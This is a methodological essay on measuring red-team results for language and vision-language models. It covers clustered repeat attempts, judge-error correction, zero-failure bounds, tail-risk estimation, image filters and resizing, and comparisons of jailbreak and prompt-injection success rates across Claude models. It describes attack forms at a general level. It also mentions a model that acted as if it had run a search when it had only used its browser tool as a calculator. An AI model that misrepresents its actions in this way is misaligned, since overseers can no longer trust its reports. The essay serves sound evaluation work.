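Testers learn far more about the success rate per attempt from trying new prompts than from repeating old ones. They need repeats only to find out what a persistent attacker could do.

Published sample sizes often combine repeated runs with distinct scenarios. Anthropic's behavioural audit of Claude Opus 4.5 used about 1,800 automated investigations per model, running each of about 600 scenarios three times. These are equivalent to between 600 and 1,800 independent investigations, depending on how similar the repeats were.

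The difference is larger in the company's tests of prompt injection in a web browser. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported the share of attempts that succeeded, with each result based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. If the attacker used all 100 attempts each time, a result covers only 22 to 32 environments. The rate for Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards was 1.4%. That could mean that nearly every attempt worked in one or two environments in a hundred, or that one or two attempts in a hundred worked in each environment, in which case a persistent attacker would always get through.

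A tester who has the full log doesn't need to estimate ρ. They can draw 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keep all the attempts on each prompt, and recalculate the rate. Doing this a few thousand times shows how much the rate varies with the choice of prompts.

### Correcting the invented log

The 8.6% rate also includes the judge's mistakes. Suppose human readers have found that the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The judge saw only the 686 text responses, so it could not raise a false alarm on a blocked request. If *S* of those responses were real successes,

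84 = 0.90 × *S* + 0.05 × (686 − *S*)

Subtracting 0.05 × 686 = 34.3 from both sides leaves 49.7 = 0.85 × *S*, so *S* is about 58.5. The corrected rate for the deployed system is 58.5 / 980, or 6.0%. About 31 of the judge's 84 flags would be false alarms, and it would have missed about six real successes. Applying the correction formula directly to 8.6% would give 4.2%, which is too low because the formula assumes the judge also raises false alarms on blocked requests.

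The interval takes four more steps, with ρ assumed to be 0.6:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Design effect, with 4.9 usable attempts per prompt | 1 + 3.9 × 0.6 | 3.34 |
| Equivalent independent requests | 980 / 3.34 | 293 |
| Standard error of the corrected rate | √(0.0857 × 0.9143 / 293) / 0.85 | 1.9 points |
| 95% interval | 6.0% ± 1.96 × 1.92 points | 2.2% to 9.7% |

The division by 0.85 is needed because the correction magnifies random variation along with the rate. The calculation uses the simpler normal interval because the corrected rate is no longer a plain proportion. Applying the same correction to Wilson limits gives 2.8% to 10.4%. The estimated rate is about 6%, with an interval of roughly 2% to 10%. Ignoring the clustering would have given an interval of 3.9% to 8.0%.

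Even the wider interval assumes that the judge's error rates are exact. If the 5% false-alarm rate came from 10 false alarms on 200 harmless answers, the Wilson interval for that rate is 2.7% to 9.0%. Across that range, with nothing else changed, the corrected rate would fall from about 8% to about 3%. Reading all 84 flagged responses would help more than sending more requests, because it would remove the false alarms and leave only the misses to estimate.

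### When nothing succeeds

A test with no successes still puts a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no success in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so

upper limit ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, if n independent draws produce no success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 draws. If the true rate were 1%, 300 draws would produce no success about one time in twenty. The Wilson formula gives 1.3% for the same data because it allows for error on both sides.

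Each draw has to be a different prompt. If the 300 requests were 30 prompts sent ten times each, and repeats of a prompt always gave the same result, the limit would be nearly 10%.

The same problem affects lower limits. In RefusalBench's control test, several models refused all 75 attempts. When every trial has the same result, the lower Wilson limit simplifies to *n* / (*n* + 3.84). For 75 independent trials, it is 75 / 78.84 = 95.1%, just above the 95% refusal rate that RefusalBench expects of a well-aligned model. But the 75 attempts were 15 prompts sent five times each. If only the prompts are independent, the limit is 15 / 18.84 = 79.6%. The results can't show which figure is closer, because ρ can't be estimated when every attempt ends the same way.

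Missed successes raise the limit further. If a judge that catches 90% of real successes flags no attempts, the 1% limit becomes 1% / 0.9 = 1.1%. If the judge catches only 27%, as OpenAI Moderation did in one earlier comparison, the limit becomes 3.7%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent draws from a wider population, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 2.3%. But developers usually write or select their scenarios, so the limit applies to a hypothetical population of similar scenarios, and nobody knows how closely that population resembles what attackers will try.

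Such a limit does not cover a stronger attacker, however large *n* is. The calculation accounts only for chance variation and assumes that future attempts come from the same source as the tested ones. A new attack method, or a kind of prompt that the tester left out, is a different source with its own failure rate. For example, VentureBeat reports that all 200 prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With extra safeguards, the success rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

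### Failures too rare to see

By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a million requests takes about three million requests without a failure. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates from far fewer requests.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to open models 10,000 times each and showed that a single attempt can miss harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests, but at least one of 10,000 random samples was harmful for 74.0%. For Olmo 3, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The larger figures may be too high, because an automated judge labeled the answers and one false alarm in 10,000 is enough to count a request as harmful.

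Their shortcut is importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and give each harmful answer the weight

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a given successful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a success. Adding up these fractions and dividing by the number of samples gives an estimate of the original model's success rate. With 500 samples, the method could estimate chances of about one in 10,000, and it generally matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it needs the model's weights, so only the provider could run it on a closed model.

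In the same study, Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no attempt to trick the target. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the riskiest rewording raised the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Outside testers therefore have reason to vary their wording, because a precise estimate for one wording can be very wrong for the same request worded differently.

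In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each request's chance of producing the behaviour and study how the largest chance grows with the number of requests. In many of their tests, the logarithm of that largest chance shrank in magnitude by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a chance of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 0.1%. The natural logarithms are −9.2 and −6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 again gives −5.2, then −3.9, so the forecast is 0.6% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

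When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute if the tester can see the model's probabilities. A tester who sees only text has to sample many responses to each request, and the researchers tried this only on a smaller scale. The forecasts also extrapolate a line fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the sample, so one unusual request can change its slope. The method assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones and that attackers won't adapt, which is the assumption red-teamers have most reason to doubt.

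*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works through an ordinary API. It estimates how often random prompts make a model produce extremely long output, which wastes computing power. The method sends 1,000 prompts, keeps the 10% with the longest outputs, and makes small changes to these to get new prompts whose outputs are at least as long as the cut-off. It then repeats the selection on the new prompts. Each round moves to an event one-tenth as likely, so if 30% of the prompts reach the target length after two rounds, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

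The method estimated the probability of an output of at least 20,000 tokens at about 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude estimate took 3,700 requests, and plain random sampling with that many requests would have produced about one such output on average. In four comparisons on open models, the average estimate fell within the interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that those comparisons covered.

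The method suits output length because length is a matter of degree, so the search can measure partial progress. A judge that returns only yes or no doesn't provide that information. Filters also affect the result. Anthropic's filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet 4.6, and later rounds increasingly selected prompts that got past it.

Most of those prompts were meaningless strings of rare characters. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) kept the estimator but used prompts that read more like English. The estimate rose to about 0.37% for Sonnet 4.6 and fell to about 0.46% for GPT-5.4. Changing the source of the prompts shrank the difference between the two models from 40-fold to at most 1.6-fold.

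The most realistic test prompts are those users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has an unreleased model write the next reply and counts the failures to forecast how often they will occur after release. The company then compares the forecast with the rate in real traffic. Forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rate.

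The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause seems to have been differences between the simulation and the live product, which a confidence interval around the 1.7 would not have accounted for.

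Outside testers can run a weaker version of this exercise with public data. Williams and colleagues did so with 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data, and were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. The forecast rates are for ordinary use, so they don't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

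When a category has no failures, Williams and colleagues add half a failure to the count and one to the number of replies, so zero in 100,000 becomes 0.0005%. This keeps their error ratios finite, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003%. Simulation is also likely to miss the rarest failures. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in one million simulated conversations.

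## Testing models that accept or produce images

The invented log contained only text, so the tester knew which words had gone into the API. A vision-language model also takes images, which the provider may shrink or convert before the model processes them. The model may then give a harmless answer only because it couldn't read the image.

### From the file to the model

These models divide an image into small square patches and process them much as they process text tokens. Providers limit the number of patches, so large images are scaled down. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact rule for Claude, whose patches are 28 pixels square. Models from Claude 4.7 onwards accept up to 4,784 patches and 2,576 pixels on the longer side, and earlier models accept up to 1,568 patches and 1,568 pixels. An A4 page scanned at 1,075 × 1,520 pixels is within the older pixel limit but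 needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, so an earlier model receives it at 924 × 1,307.

OpenAI lets customers choose a level of image detail, but the levels mean different things on different models. On GPT-6 Astra, "low" shrinks the image to fit within 512 × 512 pixels, while on GPT-5.4 it allows more patches than "high". Google sets a maximum number of tokens per image, from 280 to 2,240 on Gemini 3 models, and its default differs between model generations.

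Suppose a tester sends a screenshot of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels that contains a line of text 20 pixels high. The providers' rules give these results:

| Model and setting | Size the model receives | Height of the text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude before 4.7 | 1,456 × 819 | 7.6 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 or later | 2,576 × 1,449 | 13.4 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 288 | 2.7 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 3,840 × 2,160 | 20 pixels |

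An attack that relies on small text in an image could fail on Claude Opus 4.6 and succeed on 4.7 only because the newer model can read the text. A tester might wrongly blame weaker refusal training.

Testers can avoid most of this by resizing images themselves. Anthropic's API has a setting that rejects an oversized image instead of shrinking it, and OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* shows the dimensions after resizing. Testers can't control some other changes. Anthropic converts formats, corrects the orientation, and turns PDF pages into images at a size the customer can't set. A gateway or app on the route may also recompress the file, and Anthropic's *Vision* warns that heavy compression can make text hard to read. The log should include the exact file, its dimensions and the detail setting. Sending the file is safer than sending a web link, because the linked image may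 change.

### Filters on images

A provider can screen an uploaded image by classifying the picture, or by extracting any words with text recognition and screening those. Outsiders usually can't tell which method it uses, or whether the filter checks the original file or the resized copy that the model receives. Depending on these choices, the filter might miss small print that the model can read, or block words that the model couldn't have read.

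Some blocks apply to a whole type of image. OpenAI blocks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. A tester who distorts letters to see how well a model reads them might accidentally trigger that block.

Systems that produce images can also check the finished picture. Google reports blocked prompts separately from blocked images, and for some categories, such as violence, it uses different numeric codes for the two. A tester can therefore identify which stage intervened, which isn't possible with many text interfaces. If the model itself refuses to draw something, it usually returns text with the ordinary finish reason "STOP". For pictures of celebrities or children, however, one code covers both prompts and images, and one of the reasons in Google's *FinishReason* means only "other miscellaneous issue".

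The model that generates an image may not be the one the tester requested. In one of OpenAI's interfaces, the tester requests a language model, which calls an image tool, and the tool selects the image model. A refusal could come from either model or from a filter around them.

### Four explanations for a harmless result

Suppose the tester types the immobiliser question into an image, uploads it and asks the model to answer the question shown. The reply contains no working instructions. There are four main explanations, and each has a control that helps to test it.

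| Explanation | Typical sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A filter blocked the image | An error, a block code or no text | A harmless image of the same form |
| The model refused | Text that declines | The same content as text |
| The model misread the image | An irrelevant or confused answer | A request to describe the image |
| The model understood and answered safely | A relevant answer without the prohibited detail | All three |

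The harmless image should have the same size, file format, typeface and layout as the test image, but contain a harmless question, such as how to replace the battery in a car key. If the system also blocks this image, the filter is probably reacting to the image's form rather than the question. If the system answers correctly, the filter allows the format and the model can read the text in it.

To check whether the model can read the original image, the tester should ask it to describe or transcribe the image in a separate conversation, because a description given first would become part of the attack. The system may refuse to transcribe a harmful question even if the model can read it. In that case, the best available substitute is the model's accuracy on harmless images of the same form.

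Sending the question as plain text shows whether the content alone leads to a refusal. If the system refuses the text and can transcribe the image, it probably refused the image because of the content. If it answers the text harmfully but not the image, the image may have passed through stricter filters, or the model may have misread it. The text version may face different filters, so this comparison alone can't show which component was responsible.

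If filters are left aside and a misread image never leads to a harmful answer, then

harmful answer rate = share of images read correctly × share of those answered harmfully

Suppose system A can read the text in 95% of the test images and answers 10% of those harmfully, for an overall harmful-answer rate of 9.5%. System B can read 40% and answers 20% of those harmfully, for an overall rate of 8%. B is twice as likely to answer harmfully when it can read an image, but its lower overall rate makes it look slightly safer. An attacker could exploit B's weakness by making the text larger.

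### Why misreading needs its own control

Current models can still misread simple pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark.

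The 73% is a share of errors, so it doesn't mean that models misread most images. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, which makes errors more common than in ordinary use. But the result shows that visual errors persist in models that rarely fail elsewhere. Longer reasoning reduced visual errors much less than it reduced errors on text and symbols, so a tester can't assume that a higher reasoning setting will fix them.

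Consistency was also a weakness. When Kelly and colleagues required models to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the top five averaged 85.8%. One correct description of a test image is therefore weak evidence that the model read it correctly during the attack. Testers should ask for the description several times and report how often it was right.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) is a larger set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, in seven categories including reading text and tracking objects. It excludes ambiguous questions so that errors would reflect poor perception more than misunderstood instructions. A tester could use questions like these to measure a system's visual perception separately from its safety, though they won't match the fonts and layouts of a particular attack.

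### UniSAFE

A unified multimodal model can both interpret and produce text and images. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial systems and 13 open models on 6,802 scenarios covering seven tasks. They adapted a description of an unsafe result to several tasks, so that the target stayed the same while the form of the request changed. In one example, the model has to combine two harmless pictures, one of someone washing a puppy and one of a bleach bottle, so a filter that checks each image separately would flag neither.

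The table gives the attack success rates. The averages for open models are calculated from the paper's results and cover only the models that could attempt each task.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Open models, average (number) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Create an image from text | 26.4% | 44.0% | 61.1% (12) |
| Edit an image | 29.0% | 51.6% | 47.3% (8) |
| Edit an image over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% | 37.4% (8) |
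| Combine two images | 34.8% | 43.5% | 27.6% (3) |
| Answer text with text | 6.2% | 36.4% | 45.5% (11) |
| Answer an image with text | 5.5% | 26.5% | 32.3% (11) |
| Answer an image and text with text | 12.7% | 36.0% | 36.6% (11) |

Both commercial systems failed more often when they had to produce an image. For Gemini, the comparison also involves two models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced the images and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the text. The failure rates are averages across three automated judges, whose results sometimes differed widely. For GPT-5 on the last task, the three rates were 5.1%, 9.5% and 23.5%.

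Lee, Cho and colleagues also divided the commercial systems' refusals into system-level refusals, which are errors or empty responses, and model-level refusals, in which the model declines in text. GPT-5 refused much more often than Gemini on every task. When the task called for text, most of GPT-5's refusals were model-level, while most of Gemini's were system-level. When the task called for an image, all refusals by both were system-level.

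This is more informative than a single refusal rate, but the sorting method was crude. The software identified model-level refusals by searching the first 20 characters of each reply for 12 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". It would miss a reply that begins "Unfortunately, I can't", because the first 20 characters end at "can". Like other phrase searches, it could also count an apology followed by compliance as a refusal. The researchers say they checked by hand that the phrases covered all the model-level refusals in their data, which addresses missed refusals better than false matches.

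Counting errors as system-level refusals risks repeating Erdem's mistake with overloaded servers. The absence of model-level refusals on image tasks is also a little surprising, since Google's documentation says that a model usually responds in text when it declines to draw something. Filters may have caught every request the model would have refused. But the software may also have looked only for an image and recorded written refusals as empty responses, and the published categories can't rule that out.

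The open models show the clearest signs of misreading. None of them refused a request or returned a safety error, so neither a filter nor a refusal can explain their harmless outputs. Yet on the two most complex image tasks, they had lower average attack success rates than the commercial systems. Lee, Cho and colleagues suspect that the open models often didn't understand the instructions and produced arbitrary pictures, which happened to be safe.

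Show-o, a small open model, had an attack success rate of 0% when it answered images with text, while its successor, Show-o2, had a rate of 13.2%. On the task that combined images and text, the rate rose from 5.3% for Show-o to 39.9% for Show-o2. Show-o2 is built on a different language model, so better understanding may not be the only cause of the increase. But a tester who saw only the 0% could easily have taken Show-o for the safest model in the study.

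### Blocked memes in "Harm or Humor"

The opposite problem arises when researchers ask a model to recognise harmful content and a filter blocks the question. Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026), in *Harm or Humor*, asked models to classify 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 memes and 1,202 short videos as harmful or safe. They counted every blocked or empty response from a closed model as "harmful".

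That rule credits a model with a correct answer whenever a filter blocks a harmful joke, even if the model would have called the joke safe. The rule had little effect in this study because blocked and empty responses made up only 0.03% to 0.50% of the items, depending on the model and the medium. In Eisner's test of logic puzzles, the same rule would have determined almost the whole result for the most heavily filtered model.

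Blocked and empty responses can explain little of Gemini 3 Pro's poor performance on memes, although Sharshar and colleagues partly blame stricter safeguards. The model's accuracy was 5.1 percentage points below Gemini 2.5 Pro's in English and 13.8 points below in Arabic. Only 18 of its 6,005 responses were blocked or empty. Even if all 18 had been in one language and marked wrong, they would have lowered accuracy by at most 0.5 points in English or 0.8 in Arabic. Blocks were also counted as "harmful", which can only increase the number of harmful memes caught, so they can't explain why the model missed so many. The researchers' other explanation, that the newer model judged such memes more leniently, fits the figures better.

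Some of the open models seem to have struggled to read the memes. InternVL2-8B detected 45.6% of openly harmful memes in English and 8.6% in Arabic, which the researchers attribute partly to poor recognition of Arabic text. A tester who writes test images in several languages therefore needs a control in each language to check whether the model can read the text.

### Test images from open models

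Red-teamers often develop test images on an open model, which they can run without limits, and then send them to a closed one. Many studies before 2025 used the open model's weights to tune the pixels of these images. They showed that such attacks sometimes work on closed models too, but they measured success rates on models and filters that providers have since replaced.

If an image tuned on another model produces a confirmed harmful answer from a closed system, the closed system has failed, but this doesn't show that the two models share a weakness. The tester should also send an untuned image with the same content, because if that works equally well, the tuning wasn't responsible.

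When an attack that works on an open model fails on a closed one, the result is harder to interpret. The closed model may resist the attack, a filter may have blocked the image, or resizing may have destroyed the fine changes to its pixels. Testers can check for the resizing problem by shrinking the image to the provider's published dimensions and trying it again on the open model. If the attack no longer works there, its failure on the closed system is not evidence of safety.

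UniSAFE gives recent evidence on a simpler kind of transfer, in which open and closed systems receive the same untuned scenarios. The two groups had different weak points. Among the four image-producing tasks, creating an image from text was the most successful attack on the open models and the least successful on GPT-5. Combining two images worked best on GPT-5 and, on average, worst on the open models. Only three open models could combine images. On those three, creating an image from text was still the most successful attack, but editing over several turns succeeded slightly less often than combining images.

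A tester who used the open models to decide which attacks to keep might therefore have dropped the one that worked best on GPT-5. That attack may have failed on the open models because they couldn't do the task, while a more capable model could follow the instructions and produce the harmful picture. Before discarding a test image that fails on an open model, the tester should check that the model can do a harmless version of the task.

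## Comparing models, versions and providers

In UniSAFE, the attack that worked best on GPT-5 worked worst, on average, on the open models. The choice of attack could therefore have changed which system looked safer to a tester who tried only one. Most other choices in a test can have the same effect, so anyone comparing rates from two tests has to check that the tests match.

### What has to match

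| Condition | Possible effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Goals | A list with many hacking requests favours a system whose filter targets hacking |
| Attempts per goal | The system that faced more attempts looks weaker |
| Attacker | A more capable attacking model or person raises the rate |
| Judge | Errors that differ between systems create a gap or hide one |
| Access route | An app may pass a blocked request to another model where the API returns nothing |
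| Dates | The provider may have changed the filters between the two tests |
| Treatment of blocks | Counting blocks as safe gives a lower rate than leaving them out |

The same judge can make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made this mistake on other models. They also cite evidence that measured rates fall as the target model writes longer outputs, perhaps because judges make different errors on long texts. Both systems should therefore have the same limit on output length.

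Mismatches are hard to fix afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

### Three Claude models under the same two attacks

Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, matched most of these conditions in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The study tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 through the same gateway. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, according to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). The attacks started from 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, and open models without working refusal training wrote the requests.

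All three models faced two kinds of attack. In adaptive search, the attacking model rewrites its requests for up to three rounds, based on the replies. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the goal once in persuasive terms, without feedback. Franco counts each goal under each attack as one attempt, even if a search involves many requests, so the rates below are shares of goals.

During the attacks, a scoring model flagged possible successes. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged responses, and Franco counted a response as a success if at least four judges rated it harmful.

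| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also faced two other kinds of attack, which Franco leaves out of the three-way comparison. One kind disguised each goal in six fixed ways and almost never worked. Pooling all the attacks on each model would have given success rates of 2.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.9% for Fable 5, and left Fable 5.1 at 8.2%. Opus 4.8 would then have looked four times as safe as Fable 5.1, mostly because it had faced 46,956 weak attempts that Fable 5.1 had not.

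The ranking also depends on the mix of goals. Fable 5 had the lowest rate in nine of the ten categories, so it would come first under almost any mix, but the order of the other two varies. Attacks succeeded on 9.24% of cybersecurity attempts against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1, while the rates for fraud and other crime were about 8.2% and 13.5%, respectively. A company worried mainly about malware would therefore prefer Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, the reverse of the overall ranking.

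### The judging rule

Franco kept each judge's verdict, which makes it possible to recalculate the combined rates under stricter and more lenient rules.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 (main rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
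| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest if one or two judges are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if at least three must agree.

The scoring model may explain part of that reversal, because the judges saw only the responses it had flagged. In the search against Fable 5.1, the attacking model scored the responses itself, and the judges confirmed 93.8% of those it flagged. A different model scored the search against Opus 4.8, and the judges confirmed only 54.4%. These percentages imply that the judges reviewed about 730 responses from the Fable 5.1 search and 1,230 from the Opus 4.8 search. The more selective scorer may have lowered Fable 5.1's rate, even under the most lenient rule, by leaving out responses that the judges would have counted.

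Requiring all five judges to agree instead of four halves Fable 5.1's rate and cuts Opus 4.8's by three-quarters, although Franco says that every model's rate falls by a similar factor. A unanimous verdict depends largely on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which confirmed only 20% of all flagged responses, while the other four judges each confirmed 58% to 67%. Fable 5.1's rate may have fallen less because its harmful answers were more blatant, or because Gemini reacts differently to the way that model writes.

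Franco also argues that the panel's biases do not change the gaps between models because every model faced the same panel. This holds only if the judges made the same errors on each model's answers. Checking it would require human-labelled answers from each of the three models, including some that the scoring model did not flag. So far Franco has read only small samples of confirmed successes. About a fifth of them opened with a refusal or a caution, but most of those went on to supply the harmful content, so a reader who saw only the first lines would have mistaken them for refusals.

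### A new attacker in the second round

Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in one round, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later using a stronger attacking model that had since become available. The rise from 2.72% for Fable 5 to 8.19% for Fable 5.1 therefore reflects a change of attacker as well as target.

Franco gives three reasons to doubt that the new attacker explains the whole rise. The two attacking models are similar in size and belong to the same family. A stronger attacker should not make any goal harder to achieve, yet the search's success rate on child-safety goals fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. A stronger attacker should also help about equally with both kinds of attack, but the success rate rose 18-fold under persuasion and less than twofold under search.

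The third reason is the weakest, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacking model writes a single request, while a search can recover from a poor start. A model that writes better might therefore gain much more in one-shot persuasion than in a search. Franco accepts that the size of the rise is uncertain and defends only its direction. Repeating the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would separate the two explanations, but Franco has not done this.

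The filters may have changed too. Franco does not date the first round, so the 2.72% could come from before or after Anthropic revised Fable 5's safeguards in July and August.

### Comparing only the attempts that got a response

Across both attacks, Opus 4.8 returned text in 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 in 76.4% and Fable 5 in 56.1%. A blank response cannot count as a success, so Franco recalculated the success rates without the blanks.

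| Attack and attempts counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Search, text responses only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, text responses only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 almost disappears under search. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage there came largely from declining to reply, and that the search breaks the two models at nearly the same rate when they do reply.

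Franco calls the text responses "answered" attempts, but they include written refusals, since Anthropic returns a model's own refusals as ordinary text. The bigger problem is that the two models answered different prompts. Whatever made Fable 5 return so many blanks also determined which attempts counted toward its rate, and Opus 4.8's rate covers a different, larger set of attempts.

The published rates give the size of each selection. Dividing the rate for all attempts by the rate for text responses gives the share of searches that ended with text:

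- Opus 4.8: 8.52 / 10.13 = 84%
- Fable 5: 5.02 / 9.74 = 52%

For every 1,000 goals, Opus 4.8 returned text on about 841 and gave 85 harmful answers, while Fable 5 returned text on about 516 and gave 50. Assume for simplicity that Opus 4.8 also returned text on all of those 516 goals. Its 85 harmful answers could still have been mostly on those goals or mostly on others.

| Opus 4.8's harmful answers on the 516 shared goals | Opus 4.8's rate on them | Fable 5's rate on them |
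|---:|---:|---:|
| 85 | 16.5% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 9.7% |

All three rows are consistent with the published figures. In the first row, Fable 5 is clearly safer on the shared goals, but in the last row it is five times as likely to give a harmful answer.

Franco describes the persuasion results as differences among prompts that all three models answered, but the calculation uses a separate set of attempts for each model. With the individual records, Franco could compare only the goals on which every model returned text. That would be fairer, but it would exclude any goal that at least one system blocked. Under adaptive search, the prompts for the same goal would still differ between models, because the attacking model writes each new request in response to the last reply.

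### How the ranking could change without blanks

If the blank responses are treated like the blocked requests in the invented log, the worst-case bounds are:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search | 8.5% to 24% | 5.0% to 53% | 8.8% to 36% |
| Persuasion | 3.0% to 5% | 0.4% to 39% | 7.6% to 27% |

Under search, all three ranges overlap, so the data don't determine how the models would rank if every request got an answer. Fable 5 could be the safest of the three or by far the least safe. Karne's finding that filters mostly block what a model would refuse anyway suggests narrower ranges. If blank attempts would have failed no more often than the others, the ranges are 8.5% to 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% to 9.7% for Fable 5, which still overlap.

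Under persuasion, Opus 4.8's whole range lies below Fable 5.1's, so Opus 4.8 would have the lower judged rate whatever the blanks concealed. This result is firmer than the comparison of text responses, but it still depends on the judges, and the two models faced different attackers.

The bounds are less reliable for a search, because if an early blank had been a reply, the attacker could have used it to improve later prompts.

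### Ranking the deployed systems

A company that wants to know which product is harder to misuse can count blocks as failed attacks. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under search works well for that purpose because both faced the same goals, attacker, judges and gateway in the same round. The gap was 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 4.3 if the goals are treated as independent. As a deployed system, Fable 5 was therefore harder to break than Opus 4.8 with this attack through this gateway.

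A study with only 100 goals per system could not have established that, because the interval would have run from about −3 to 10 points. A test needs about 800 goals per system for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations of language models make comparisons unreliable, and extends the analysis to rare failures.

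The ranking depends on the blanks being filter blocks. Opus 4.8 is not on Anthropic's current list of models with safety classifiers, yet about 16% of its searches ended without text, so some blanks probably had another cause. Franco also reports a routing bug and a campaign that ran out of credit. If almost all of Fable 5's blanks were technical failures, the right rates to compare would be 10.13% and 9.74%, and there would be no clear ranking. That seems unlikely, because Opus 4.8 returned text in about 98% of persuasion attempts through the same gateway and Fable 5 in only about 61%. The status fields would show how many of the blanks were filter blocks.

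The access route could also change the ranking. As *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had answered every search that ended blank, and had failed on 8.52% of them, Fable 5's rate would have been

5.02% + 48% × 8.52% = 9.1%

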